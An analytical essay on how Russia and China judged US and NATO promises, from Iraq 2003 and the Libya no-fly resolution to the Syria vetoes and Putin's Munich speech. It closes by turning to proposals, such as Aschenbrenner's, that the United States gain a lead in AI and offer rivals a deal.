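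By February 2003 the United States wanted to go to war with Iraq, and Britain was seeking a second UN resolution to authorise it. On 5 March the French, Russian and German foreign ministers announced that they would not let such a resolution pass. China's foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan, said the next day that Beijing "endorses and supports" their statement, according to PBS NewsHour's *China Backs Statement Opposing War Resolution* (2003). The United States, Britain and Spain dropped their draft without a vote, and the invasion began on 20 March. As in 1999, the Americans had gone to war without a UN mandate, but this time several of their main allies also opposed them.

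After more than a year of searching, American inspectors concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its stock of chemical weapons in 1991 and had stopped trying to build a nuclear weapon. Bush had asked other governments to accept American judgment about hidden threats, and in the first big case that judgment was wrong. Anyone who thought he was sincere now knew that the United States could start a preventive war by mistake. People who thought American intelligence was too good to make such a mistake would conclude that he had lied. Chinese officials had reasoned in much the same way about the bombing of their embassy.

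### Two mild responses

Vladimir Putin called the Iraq war a serious political mistake, and the Russian parliament delayed ratifying the Moscow Treaty on nuclear cuts until May 2003. But Putin said Russia had no interest in an American defeat. Unlike Yeltsin, who had broken off contacts with NATO over Kosovo, he maintained them, and he did not make his harshest attack on American unilateralism until a speech in Munich in 2007.

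China was quieter still. Tkacik and Gardiner of the Heritage Foundation reported in *China will "Stand Aside" on Iraq* (2003) that Jiang Zemin had reassured Bush at his Texas ranch the previous October, and that Tang repeated the message to Colin Powell on the way to lunch at the United Nations in February. This is a second-hand account of a very short conversation, but it fits the conduct of China's diplomats, who endorsed other countries' threats to block the resolution and made none of their own. SLDinfo's *China and Iraq* (2012) describes the approach as temperate and skilful in not antagonising Washington.

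Russia and China both had relations with the United States to protect. Putin still hoped that cooperation against terrorism would earn Russia a better place in the West. China had gained from the same campaign, because the United States had agreed to list a Uighur separatist group as terrorists, which gave Beijing political cover for a crackdown in Xinjiang. France and Germany also did much of the arguing against the war, so the Americans directed most of their anger at them. Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, reportedly wanted to punish France, ignore Germany and forgive Russia.

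The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing's Two-Pronged Iraq Policy* describes a flurry of Chinese diplomacy and says the Iraq crisis let Beijing use its permanent seat on the UN Security Council to gain influence in the Middle East. The war then kept the United States busy. Campbell, Patel and Weitz (2008), in *The Ripple Effect*, wrote that few nations had profited as much from America's wars as China. They thought the war had given Beijing more diplomatic room, in Asia and beyond, and had made the United States less able to slow China's military modernisation, though they did not think it had caused China's rise. They also thought the war had strengthened the Chinese leadership's commitment to non-interference in other countries' affairs.

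Russia and China could oppose the invasion of Iraq without risking much, and then wait. In May 2003 both voted for a resolution that recognised the United States and Britain as the occupying powers there. Their restraint is very weak evidence of how far they trusted Bush.

### Why "we are a democracy" did not reassure

That December Wang Jisi, still director of the Institute of American Studies in Beijing, published an essay in the Study Times, the newspaper of the Party school that trains senior officials. Wang (2003) argued in *The Expansion of Democracy Leads to Escalation of Hegemonic Thinking* that American democracy had strengthened American hegemony.

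Wang argued that early American expansion drew on white racism and a Protestant sense of destiny, neither of which appealed much to foreigners. After the Second World War, Americans widened their democracy by desegregating the army, extending civil rights and admitting immigrants from all over the world. Without a common race, religion or culture, they needed shared beliefs to hold them together, and they found these in freedom, democracy and human rights. Their leaders then had to show these beliefs abroad, because foreign policy serves domestic politics. Immigrants who had been dissidents at home also pressed the United States to intervene in their old countries. In Wang's account, diversity gave Washington talented people such as Henry Kissinger, Madeleine Albright and Colin Powell. He called the belief in liberty the spiritual foundation of American hegemony and democracy its "institutional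 base".

Wang thought Americans saw their country as a kind of company that benefits everyone else while pursuing its own profit, so whatever the United States did for itself would also be good for the world. Kristol and Kagan could have accepted most of that description.

Wang agreed with much of what John Ikenberry had written about American restraint. Congress, rival departments, the press and public opinion all limit what a president can do abroad, and American decisions are more open and predictable than those of earlier hegemons. Even under the new doctrine, Wang wrote, Washington would threaten a country publicly before attacking it, unlike Germany in Poland or the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Ikenberry thought this openness gave weaker states a reason to accept American leadership. Wang denied that it showed American "good will" and treated it as a weakness those states could use,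 since it gave them time to prepare a response and a chance to influence the decision.

Iraq partly supports his view. Bush argued for the war in public for months, and Congress, which might have stopped it, voted to authorise it. Officials in Beijing could watch every step but could not stop the war.

Wang regarded American democracy as a source of the danger, so an American who told him "we are a democracy" would not have reassured him. Sincerity would not have helped either, because Wang thought American values had played a part in all of America's recent wars. Oil, in his view, might partly explain the two wars against Iraq but did not explain Kosovo well.

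The historical part of this argument is weak. American power did grow alongside American democracy, but a huge industrial economy and victory in two world wars would explain that power without the civil-rights movement. Wang was also writing for Party officials, who had good reason to welcome the claim that democracy makes countries domineering. But if he had only wanted to please them, he probably wouldn't have dwelt on Americans' talent for self-criticism or advised that an arms race with the United States was not "worthwhile". He wanted China to study American society and use whatever restrained it. He ended by saying that the hegemonic mentality would last as long as foreigners queued for visas outside American embassies.

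### Resolution 1973

In February 2011 Libyans rose against Muammar Gaddafi, who had ruled them for more than forty years. The Security Council imposed sanctions on his government, and China voted for them. By the middle of March Gaddafi's army was approaching Benghazi, the rebels' main city. On 17 March the Council adopted Resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with Russia, China, Germany, India and Brazil abstaining (United Nations, *Security Council Approves 'No-Fly Zone' over Libya*, 2011).

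The resolution allowed governments to take "all necessary measures", the usual UN phrase for force, to protect civilians under threat of attack. It also banned flights over Libya and ruled out any foreign occupation force. The French foreign minister, Alain Juppé, said there might be only hours left. Susan Rice, the American ambassador, said the Council's clear purpose was to protect Libyan civilians and that Libyans should decide their own future. Those who voted in favour stressed that their only aim was to protect civilians.

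The Council had thus limited the purpose of the war but hardly limited the means. It set no date for the operation to end and no test for when civilians would be safe. Russia and China both doubted the sponsors' intentions, and either could have vetoed the resolution. Once they let it pass, they lost that leverage, because only a new resolution could withdraw the permission, and the United States, Britain and France could each veto one.

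Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, complained that nobody had told him who would enforce the measures, how, or within what limits. China's ambassador, Li Baodong, said his delegation had asked specific questions and received no answers. He said China had let the resolution pass because of the wishes of the Arab League, which had asked for a no-fly zone, and the African Union.

Abstaining was a larger step for Russia than for China. According to the journal Russia in Global Affairs, Russia had vetoed sanctions on Zimbabwe in 2008 as a matter of principle, although it had no interests there. The decision on Libya came from Dmitry Medvedev, president since 2008, who was trying to improve relations with Barack Obama. A 2011 Carnegie Endowment paper called it an "unprecedented and pivotal moment" in Russian foreign policy. For China, abstaining was normal. The Stimson Center, a Washington research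 group, counted only six Chinese vetoes since 1971 and saw no change of principle in this abstention. China's abstention is therefore weaker evidence of trust than it first appears.

### From Benghazi to Tripoli

Air strikes began on 19 March and stopped Gaddafi's army outside Benghazi. Later that month Obama said it would be a mistake to widen the military mission to include regime change. In April he, David Cameron and Nicolas Sarkozy wrote jointly that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power. They said NATO would keep operating as long as he ruled. The African Union proposed a ceasefire, which the rebels refused because it left Gaddafi in place.

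NATO aircraft kept striking Gaddafi's forces as the rebels advanced, and Tripoli fell in August. AFP's *World welcomes Libyan 'revolution' leaders to UN* (2011) reports that Obama welcomed the new government in September and said the strikes would continue as long as civilians were under threat. In October NATO aircraft hit a convoy in which Gaddafi was trying to escape, and rebel fighters caught and killed him.

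Western leaders argued that they could not protect civilians while leaving Gaddafi in power. He had ordered the attacks and ignored the Security Council's first resolution, and a ceasefire would have left the people of Benghazi dependent on his word. This argument is persuasive for the spring of 2011 but much less so for the autumn, when the rebels were besieging Gaddafi's home town of Sirte and civilians there needed protection from both armies. Even at its strongest, it confirms the point that mattered to Moscow and Beijing. If protecting civilians required overthrowing the government, the resolution's sponsors had asked for permission to do so while describing something smaller. They may not have known this in March, but a rival would still learn that even a sincere promise to limit force may not hold once the war has begun.

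### How surprised were they?

The air strikes cannot have surprised anyone in Moscow. Within days, the Russian foreign ministry complained that the coalition was going too far. In *Kremlin's Libya About-Face*, an opinion piece in The Moscow Times, Kuznetsova (2011) responded by asking how else the ministry had expected anyone to enforce the resolution. She thought it childish to suggest that the coalition had "tricked" Russia. The German ambassador had also hinted at Gaddafi's fate on the night of the vote, when he said to the Council that its intention was to tell Gaddafi and his associates "that their time is over".

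Russia's leaders disagreed in public. On 21 March Putin, then prime minister, called the resolution deficient and compared it to "a mediaeval summons to a crusade", in the translation by OSW (2011), a Polish research institute. A few hours later Medvedev rejected the comparison and said he had personally ordered the abstention. "I do not consider this resolution to be wrong," he said, as quoted in Trend's *Medvedev considers "crusade" expression regarding situation in Libya 'inadmissible'* (2011). At the G8 summit in May he joined the Western leaders in declaring that Gaddafi must go. He is unlikely to have been shocked that they still wanted Gaddafi gone in August, though he had hoped Russia would mediate a negotiated exit.

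The best study of the Chinese side is *Chinese Views of the Syrian Conflict*, in which the American scholar Michael Swaine sorted Chinese statements by how much official authority they carried. He found that Beijing had concluded that the United States and NATO had grossly exceeded their mandate in Libya, and that it "apparently" felt betrayed and misled. His sources were public, so they show what China's government wanted others to think it felt. He also notes that Chinese criticism followed complaints from the Arab League, whose request had persuaded China to abstain.

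Both governments asked what the limits were, got no answer, and took a chance on the stated purpose, so "deceived" is too strong a word for either.

### The vetoes on Syria

Russia and China did not take that chance again with Syria. In 2011 the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, also turned his army on protesters. That October, the month Gaddafi died, Russia and China vetoed a European draft resolution that condemned Assad and threatened sanctions. In February 2012 they vetoed an Arab and Western peace plan under which Assad would step aside, though all thirteen other Security Council members voted for it, and in July they vetoed sanctions. By 2014 China had used its veto ten times, four of them on Syria by the Stimson Center's count.

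The February draft is the most telling of these because its sponsors had included a clause stating that it authorised no military measures. Swaine writes that China's leaders refused to accept assurances that such resolutions would not lead to intervention. Qu Xing, the head of the foreign ministry's research institute, attributed the July veto partly to fear that the West would bombard another Arab country, as it had Libya. Chinese officials also stopped short of applying the "responsibility to protect", a principle all UN members endorsed in 2005, which obliges the world to act when a government commits mass atrocities against its own people.

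Russia had other reasons to protect Assad. He was an old ally who bought Russian weapons and let the Russian navy use a port at Tartus. Moscow might have vetoed these drafts even if NATO had never intervened in Libya. China had much less at stake in Syria, so its vetoes are better evidence of Libya's influence. But China also risked less by offending the Syrian opposition than it had in Libya, where it had large investments and did not want to offend whichever side won. One Chinese analyst thought that Russia's support mattered more to China than that of many Arab countries. China said it abstained in March 2011 out of deference to the Arab League, but a year later it vetoed drafts that the League supported.

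### Which war did more damage

The Iraq war was much larger than the Libyan one and did more harm to America's general reputation. But Russia and China still worked with American drafts at the Security Council, and over the next seven years they voted for several rounds of sanctions on Iran and North Korea. They seem to have learned from Iraq to put the limits in writing. They had the Council cite Article 41 of the UN Charter, which covers only measures short of force, so that nobody could later read the sanctions as permission for war.

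Libya damaged trust in Western promises more than Iraq did, because the limits on force were in writing and Western governments exceeded them. Bush had attacked Iraq over Russian and Chinese objections, so he had not misused their consent. In 2011 the Western governments needed both countries to stand aside, told them what the force was for, and then used it for something else. Russia and China had been willing to let a resolution authorising force for a stated purpose pass eight years after the invasion of Iraq, but within a year of the Libya intervention they rejected a draft that expressly ruled force out.

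A change of leader in Moscow explains only part of this. Putin announced in September 2011 that he would return as president, shortly before the first Syria veto, and he had opposed the abstention on Libya. But Medvedev was still in office for the first two vetoes, and there had been no comparable change in Beijing. Both governments would still make agreements when they kept the power to block the next step. In September 2013 they voted for a resolution to remove Syria's chemical weapons. It left any punishment to a further vote, which either could veto.

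In 2003 Gaddafi gave up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in return for better relations with the United States and Britain. Neither country had promised not to attack him, and he brought on the war by sending his army against Libyans. Within days of the first air strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry nevertheless said the deal had been a trick to disarm Libya before invading it. That conclusion mattered less to Russia and China, which had never thought of giving up their nuclear weapons.

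Russian and Chinese diplomats still cite Libya. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which then blocked shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. Bahrain proposed a resolution allowing "all necessary means" to reopen it, similar to the wording of the 2011 Libya resolution. The sponsors reduced this to "all defensive means necessary", then removed the authorisation altogether and only encouraged countries to coordinate defensive efforts such as escorting merchant ships (Lederer and Amiri, 2026, *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution*). Russia and China vetoed it anyway on 7 April.

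The Russian ambassador, Nebenzia, in *Explanation of vote by Permanent Representative Vassily Nebenzia after the UNSC Vote*, recalled the "distorted" Resolution 1973 and said that trust in states that used force behind noble pretexts "was exhausted back then". China's ambassador, Fu, made the same comparison more briefly in *Explanation of Vote by China's Permanent Representative to the UN* (2026), naming Libya among the past mistakes that the Council must not repeat. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that the veto hurt Beijing because it weakened the one security body where China is America's equal.

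Libya was certainly convenient to mention. Russia and China were friendly with Iran and blamed the United States for starting a war in the middle of negotiations, which would have been reason enough to vote no. Four weeks earlier, though, they had abstained on a resolution that condemned Iran's attacks on its neighbours and contained nothing about using force.

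## Belief or pretext: comparing the episodes

By the time the Russian and Chinese ambassadors brought up Libya in April 2026, their governments had spent almost two decades combining separate complaints into a general case against the United States. Russian and Chinese leaders may believe this case or may use it to excuse things they wanted to do anyway. Comparing the episodes makes it easier to tell which.

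### The indictment

Vladimir Putin set out the Russian case on 10 February 2007 at a security conference in Munich, with the American defence secretary in the audience. In his *Speech and the Following Discussion at the Munich Conference on Security Policy* (2007), he defined a unipolar world as one with "one master, one sovereign", and said it ruined the master too. He accused the United States of using force almost without restraint, and said only the United Nations could make force legitimate. He called NATO's enlargement "a serious provocation", objected to American plans for missile defences in Europe, and complained that foreign governments were using non-governmental organisations to influence Russian politics. Russian officials had said most of this before, according to PONARS Eurasia's *Tenth Anniversary of Putin's Munich Speech* (2017), but the assertive tone caught the Western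 audience's attention.

Putin chose his facts carefully. He asked what had become of the assurances that Western leaders gave "after the dissolution of the Warsaw Pact", but the one he quoted, from NATO's secretary general Manfred Wörner, dates from May 1990, about a year before the pact dissolved. It also concerned where NATO would station its army, not which countries could join. Putin left out his own 2002 remark that Baltic membership of NATO would be no tragedy. He admitted that 1,500 Russian soldiers were still in Moldova and said Russia was willing to keep discussing them, but according to the Jamestown Foundation, Russia was obliged to withdraw them all by 2002 and missed even an extended 2003 deadline.

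The discussion after the speech is more revealing. When a German questioner said that NATO was growing because democratic countries wanted to join, Putin repeated his complaint about broken guarantees and then dropped it. "Forget these guarantees," he said, and asked why NATO had to put military infrastructure on Russia's borders. He also called George W. Bush a friend and a decent person, but he was still worried about missile defence because relations between states were "just like mathematics" and had "no personal dimensions". He argued that the American shield did not work yet, but if it ever did, it would cancel out Russia's nuclear forces and free the United States to act as it liked. Putin was willing to grant, at least in public, that the American president meant well, but he thought this was irrelevant.

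Xi Jinping and Putin issued a joint version on 4 February 2022, the *Russia-China Joint Statement on International Relations* (2022). They opposed further enlargement of NATO, the AUKUS submarine partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, and "colour revolutions", the popular uprisings that had brought down several post-Soviet governments since 2003. They criticised the United States for leaving arms-control treaties and building missile defences. They also accused "certain States" of imposing their own standards of democracy on others, and said that only a country's own people could decide whether it was democratic. They did not mention Kosovo, Iraq, Libya or Ukraine, although Russian troops were massing around Ukraine and invaded twenty days later.

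Putin affirmed in the statement that Taiwan was part of China, but Xi did not endorse Russia's claim to Crimea. After three decades of American assurances, both leaders wanted legally binding commitments. Xi supported Russia's proposals for "long-term legally binding security guarantees in Europe", and both called for a binding treaty on weapons in space, which they said confidence-building measures could not replace.

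A year later, the Chinese foreign ministry released its own paper, *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (2023), through the state news agency Xinhua. In it, Chinese officials accused the United States of political, military, economic, technological and cultural hegemony. They listed the Gulf War, which the Security Council had authorised, alongside Kosovo and Iraq. Their list of treaties that Washington had abandoned includes the Paris climate agreement but omits the ABM Treaty, and their list of American blocs omits NATO. The chapter on military hegemony does not mention the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Published four days before the first anniversary of Russia's invasion, it describes Ukraine as one of several places where the United States was waging proxy war. It also contains plain falsehoods, such as the charge that American forces used massive quantities of biological weapons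 in Kosovo and Iraq.

Chinese officials gave much more space to sanctions, the dollar and restrictions on Chinese technology companies, their grievances at the time. The paper came out during the dispute over a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and BNN Bloomberg's *China Blasts US for Military, Cultural Hegemony as Ties Sour* notes that Beijing often publishes long documents of this kind. In April 2026 a Global Times commentary by Zhang, *How is 'predatory hegemony' bringing US itself internal and external crises?*, added Iran, Venezuela, Greenland and tariff threats against American allies to the list.

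### The episodes side by side

These documents show what the two governments later found useful to remember. The table sets out what they had before them at the time.

| Episode | What the US or NATO promised, and how | Cost of going back on it | What happened | Moscow's reading and response | Beijing's reading and response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO enlargement, 1990–2004 | Inclusion and gradualness, mostly in conversation; limits on forces in the non-binding Founding Act | Russian anger | Three countries joined in 1999, seven in 2004 | Humiliation and exclusion; protested, signed the Act, cut its forces facing NATO | Part of an American design; joined Russia in verbal protest |
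| Kosovo, 1999 | In the Founding Act, no force contrary to the UN Charter | Suspended contacts with Russia | 78 days of bombing without a UN mandate; bombs hit the Chinese embassy | Russia's veto no longer counted; helped to end the war, widened the role of nuclear weapons | A precedent for Taiwan and Tibet; armed faster, agreed terms for joining the WTO |
| ABM Treaty, 2001–02 | No nationwide missile defence, in a ratified treaty with an exit clause | No legal penalty after six months' notice; possible loss of other treaties | The US gave notice and left | A mistake but no threat; dropped START II, later built weapons to evade defences | A danger to a small arsenal; muted protest, much later a larger arsenal |
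| Iraq, 2002–03 | No "hidden triggers" for war, in a speech to the Security Council | A quarrel with allies | Invasion without a second resolution | A political mistake; protected relations with Bush | Wrong, but distant; stood aside |
| Libya, 2011 | Force only to protect civilians, in a UN resolution | Russian and Chinese votes on later resolutions | Air strikes until Gaddafi fell | Leaders disagreed; later vetoes on Syria | Mandate exceeded; later vetoes on Syria |

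The United States could get out of each of these undertakings with few consequences. But the two governments do not seem to have been reacting mainly to broken promises. If they had been, the end of the ABM Treaty should have angered Russia most, because it was the only legally binding promise that Washington had made to Moscow itself. Putin took it calmly because the Americans had broken nothing by using the exit clause, and because he wanted their cooperation. The Kosovo war caused far more anger, though it broke only a general pledge.

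In most of the cases, Russia's and China's reactions depended on both what Washington had done and what they wanted from it at the time. A weaker state may keep quiet about a real grievance to get something it needs, so this pattern doesn't prove insincerity. But it does make the strength of a protest a poor measure of the distrust behind it.

### Years of cooperation

The years from 2001 to 2003 are hard to explain if American conduct was steadily teaching Moscow to distrust Washington. Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone Bush after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In October, according to Meduza's *We speak of our friendship* (2026), he told Bush that he had ordered Russian intelligence to share what it knew about the Taliban, and complained that the Americans were less open. He also helped the United States set up bases in Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan, as Person and McFaul point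 out in *What Putin Fears Most* (2022). Russia gained from a war against the Taliban, whom Putin connected with the Chechen rebels, but he would hardly have helped American soldiers into former Soviet republics if he had thought the United States was bent on ruining Russia.

Putin had also talked about joining NATO. When asked about it in 2000, he replied "Why not?", provided that Russia could be an equal partner. He raised the subject privately at his first meeting with Bush in June 2001. Yemets and Mazurenko (2025), in *US transcripts from 2001 show Putin asked Bush about Russia joining NATO*, quote him as saying "we feel left out of NATO". He said that NATO had turned down a Soviet application in 1954 for four reasons, none of which still applied, so "Perhaps Russia could be an Ally." The American record shows no reply from Bush, who moved on to another topic. Putin brought up the 1954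 refusal again at a press conference, as Fox News' *Bush and Putin Meet for the First Time* reported.

This fell short of an application. Putin wanted equality with the United States inside an alliance it led, which no other candidate asked for. But he would have had little reason to raise membership twice if he already saw NATO as an enemy to keep away.

His remarks on enlargement were milder still. In late 2001 he said Russia could not forbid the Baltic states to make their own choices. In May 2002 he called Ukraine's future relations with NATO "a matter for those two partners". The New Kontinent article *How Russia experts only tell half the story* objects that Person and McFaul quote these remarks without crucial context. Putin himself supplied some of that context in November 2001, when he said that enlargement would cease to be an issue if NATO changed its relationship with Russia.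 The following April, Meduza reports, he asked Bush to come to Rome to sign the papers for a new NATO-Russia Council before the alliance invited more members, because this would "reduce the tension and pressure in my country". He seems to have been willing to tolerate enlargement for the sake of a better relationship, though it was a nuisance at home.

According to the White House record of a call two days before the invasion of Iraq, Putin told Bush that neither the UN Charter nor international law provided for regime change, and that the "law of force" should not replace international law. He also said that their personal relations mattered more to him than the disagreement, and that he was refraining from public comment on Bush's address to the nation. If Putin had wanted only a pretext, he would have objected more loudly in public than in private.

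The call also shows that Putin himself suggested the Russian parliament's delay in ratifying the Moscow Treaty, which had looked like a protest. He proposed it to Bush "so that there is no scandal" and assured him that the treaty would pass.

Cooperation continued even after Putin's tone changed. In 2005 he and Bush were still close on the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes, according to the National Security Archive (2025), which obtained the American records of their talks through a lawsuit. At the NATO summit in Bucharest in April 2008, while the allies were arguing about Ukraine and Georgia, Russia agreed to let non-military supplies for Afghanistan cross its territory, which a White House briefing welcomed (American Presidency Project). In 2010 Dmitry Medvedev told NATO's leaders in Lisbon that the period of distance between them was over.

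China accommodated the United States for longer than Russia did and gained more from it. China developed quickly inside a trading system that the United States had built and largely ran. Li shows in *Dealing with the Ambivalent Dragon* that Chinese leaders wanted this relationship while warning one another about it. In late 1989 Deng Xiaoping said the West was waging a "smokeless world war" against socialist countries, but he also recommended more dialogue with Washington. In 1993 Jiang Zemin told Chinese ambassadors that good relations with the United States were vital to China's development, but that they should remain on guard. Jiang was addressing his own diplomats, though the Party later chose which of his speeches to publish.

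Li also tried to measure how far American engagement softened Chinese competition, counting Chinese leaders' visits to developing countries as a sign of competition. Engagement had some restraining effect but did not remove the incentive to compete. The measure is crude, since a leader may visit a country such as Brazil just to trade, and Li offers it only as a first attempt. But the result fits the rest of the record, in which China traded with the United States while preparing for trouble.

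### Fear of attack and loss of status

Governments that fear attack can be expected to react most strongly to changes in what an enemy's forces can do to them. They would worry about those changes in private and spend money on countering them. Russia and China both did so after Kosovo. Russia's long and costly work on missiles that can evade defences also fits this pattern.

The private talks of 2008 also suggest that Russia's fear was more than a pretext. Putin told Bush that a missile fired from a submarine in northern Europe would take only six minutes to reach Moscow, and that within a few minutes Russia's whole nuclear response would be "in the sky". He had a reason to frighten Bush, who was planning missile defences in Poland and the Czech Republic. But Bush had admitted the year before that he had not realised how harshly Putin would react to the plan. "That's my fault," he said. The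 two governments misunderstood each other over missile defence in the way that the theory of the security dilemma predicts.

Fear of attack is a much weaker explanation for the quarrel over NATO's membership. Russia cut its forces opposite the alliance after the Baltic states joined. In May 2022 Putin said that Finland and Sweden would pose no direct threat by joining, although he promised to respond to any new military infrastructure there. Finland's entry the next year more than doubled Russia's land border with NATO. If Russia had invaded Ukraine because it feared the alliance's approach, it should have been more alarmed.

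A government that minds its loss of status should get angry when Washington decides important matters without it, even if the decision hardly affects its safety, and calm down when Washington includes it. Yeltsin's talk of humiliation, the race to Pristina airport and Putin's complaint about being left out all fit this pattern well. Concern about status would also help explain why the 2004 enlargement, two years after the NATO-Russia Council was created, caused less anger than the plans of 1994.

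But by 2003 Russia had the council, a place in the G8 and a friendly American president, and relations still soured. One could reply that none of these gave Moscow a real say, but then almost any disappointment can count as a slight, which makes the explanation hard to test. The explanation also fits China less well. Chinese leaders cared about rank, but their country was rising, and they spent far more effort warning one another about subversion than complaining about being excluded.

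### Fear of democratic revolution

Robert Person and Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Moscow, argue that Putin's real fear was democracy. If NATO's growth had caused Russia's hostility, they reason, Russian complaints should have followed the waves of enlargement. They find instead that Putin became more hostile after democratic breakthroughs in Serbia in 2000, Georgia in 2003, Ukraine in 2004, the Arab countries in 2011, Russia itself that winter, and Ukraine again in 2013–14. Each time, they write, he cited NATO as his justification.

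The Orange Revolution of 2004 is their best example. Mass protests over a falsified election kept Putin's preferred candidate out of the Ukrainian presidency. Putin regarded Ukrainians as close kin of the Russians, so the protesters' success suggested that the same could happen in Moscow. The Baltic states had joined NATO that same year, and he had barely reacted. His remarks at Munich about foreign-funded organisations also support the argument.

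Person and McFaul also make a strong case that Putin had already blocked Ukraine's NATO membership in practice before the 2022 invasion, because the alliance would not admit a country that Russian troops partly occupied. They add that nothing in Ukraine's relations with NATO had changed in the previous year.

That last observation also weakens their own explanation, because Ukraine had not had a new revolution in the previous year either. Other dates also fit their explanation badly. By their own account, Putin deplored the Serbian uprising of 2000 but did not overreact. He went to war with Georgia almost five years after its revolution, but only four months after NATO declared in Bucharest that Georgia and Ukraine would one day become members. Yeltsin's outburst in Budapest and the crisis over Kosovo both came before any colour revolution, under a president who had come to power through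 elections.

Doris and Graham answer in *What Putin Fights For* that Putin and the Russian elite never separated NATO's expansion from the spread of democracy, and saw both as mutually reinforcing parts of a Western effort to contain Russia as a great power. If that is right, comparing dates can't show which mattered more, since a pro-Western revolution in Kyiv would also have raised the chance of Ukraine joining NATO. Person and McFaul show convincingly that enlargement alone does not explain Putin's hostility, but not that his objection to it was a pretext.

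Their argument describes China better than Russia, though they did not write about China. Chinese leaders had feared Western subversion since 1989, well before most of the episodes in the table, and Jiang and his successor Hu Jintao both kept warning of "hostile forces". Fear for the regime explains why Beijing read a humanitarian war in the Balkans as a threat to its rule in Tibet. It explains China's opening to the world less well. Leaders who feared Western influence above all would have been more reluctant to admit Western companies and send students to American universities. They took that risk because the Party also needed growth to survive.

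### A wish for dominance of their own

Russian and Chinese leaders may instead have objected to American hegemony because they wanted their own, at least in their own regions. If so, we would expect them to have asserted themselves against weaker neighbours as their power grew, whatever the United States did, and to have talked in private about territory they had lost.

In June 2001, at the same meeting where he spoke of joining NATO, Putin told Bush that the Soviet leaders had voluntarily given up thousands of square kilometres: "Ukraine, part of Russia for centuries, given away." He said this before the withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, the invasion of Iraq, the Orange Revolution and the war in Libya, so none of them can have given him the idea. Ukrainska Pravda's *US agency declassifies conversation with Bush* (2025) reports that in 2008 he told Bush that Ukraine was an artificial country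 and warned of a long confrontation if NATO admitted it. In Sochi that April he said that Russia would keep "creating problems" in Ukraine because NATO bases might be placed there. The American notes, published by the National Security Archive (2008), carry a warning that they are not a verbatim transcript, but Putin often repeated both his view of Ukraine and his objection to NATO there in later statements.

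A wish for dominance explains the 2022 invasion better than fear of NATO does. Putin had declared that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and he tried to take the capital and replace the government, which guarding a border against a distant risk would not have required. He had told the Munich audience that Russia would always act within international law, while pointing out that self-defence needed no UN approval. In 2022 he cited the self-defence article of the UN Charter to justify the invasion.

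China's conduct in the South China Sea is similar evidence on a smaller scale. From late 2013 it built artificial islands on reefs that its neighbours also claim. In September 2015 Xi, standing beside Barack Obama, said that China did not intend to militarise them, but within three years China had put missiles there. In 2016 an international tribunal found that China's claim to historic rights over most of the sea had no legal basis, and Beijing rejected the ruling. The growth of China's navy and coastguard explains the timing of the construction better than any episode in the table does, though Chinese planners also had defensive reasons to want American warships further from their coast.

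Some evidence also counts against the view that Russia and China wanted dominance. Putin helped American troops into Central Asia, which was part of any sphere of influence he could have wanted. In June 2002 he and Bush discussed terrorists hiding in Georgia, and Putin promised, "We will not go to their territory." In the 1990s China agreed to limit its forces along its borders with the Soviet successor states. Perhaps both governments were only waiting until they were stronger. Li thinks a rising power would build influence even under a perfectly benign hegemon, to fill the gap if the hegemon ever pulled back. That may well be true, but almost any period of good behaviour is compatible with waiting.

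The pretext theory is therefore strongest for Ukraine. Russia's anger over Kosovo and missile defence was largely sincere, since it appears in private records and military planning, but it doesn't explain why Putin tried to conquer Ukraine. He could have believed every complaint in his Munich speech and still used those complaints as an excuse for the invasion.

### Two different complaints

Russia and China signed the same statement in 2022, but they had reached that position for different reasons. Russian leaders complained mainly that the West had shut them out and gone back on its word. They collected and quoted Western assurances, and they wanted a say in NATO through a veto, a council or even membership.

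Chinese leaders never asked to join an American alliance. They accuse Washington of breaking its promises on Taiwan, above all a 1982 promise to reduce arms sales gradually, but they usually complain about interference. "US Hegemony and Its Perils", published by Xinhua in 2023, concludes by calling for countries to treat one another as equals and rejecting interference in other countries' internal affairs. Chinese leaders wanted access to American markets and technology, control over Taiwan, and no foreign encouragement for the Communist Party's opponents.

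The same American offer could therefore please one government and alarm the other. In November 2001 Bush promised Putin a "unique role" for Russia as NATO's partner and a new alliance between their countries. Russians had wanted such a promise since 1991. Chinese planners, who already suspected that a larger NATO would free the Americans to turn to the Pacific, had no reason to welcome it.

The two countries' complaints have since grown more alike. After 2004 Putin took up China's main grievance, foreign backing for revolutions, which Chinese leaders had feared since Tiananmen. By 2022 Xi was opposing NATO enlargement, Russia's main grievance, even though the alliance was far from China.

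## How American promises about AI leadership have been received so far

Since 2024 several Americans who work on artificial intelligence have argued that the United States and its allies should gain a large lead in the technology and use it for the general good. Kristol and Kagan had made a similar case for American power as a whole, though the AI writers have said more about what rivals would get for accepting such a lead. But the AI writers are private citizens who cannot bind the American government, and Donald Trump talks about AI mostly in terms of winning.

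### What the proposals offer rivals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most definite offer in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts, could matter as much as the American technical advantage in the Gulf War, when the coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. He also thought the leading country might even disable a rival's nuclear weapons preemptively, by tracking submarines with better sensors and sending in swarms of tiny drones.

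Aschenbrenner wrote that the United States should offer China and other adversaries a deal once it was clear that the Americans would win. Washington would guarantee "noninterference in their affairs" and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. His model was the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which offered countries help with civilian nuclear technology and which he said ultimately rested on American military power. He expected China to agree because by then its leaders would know they had lost.

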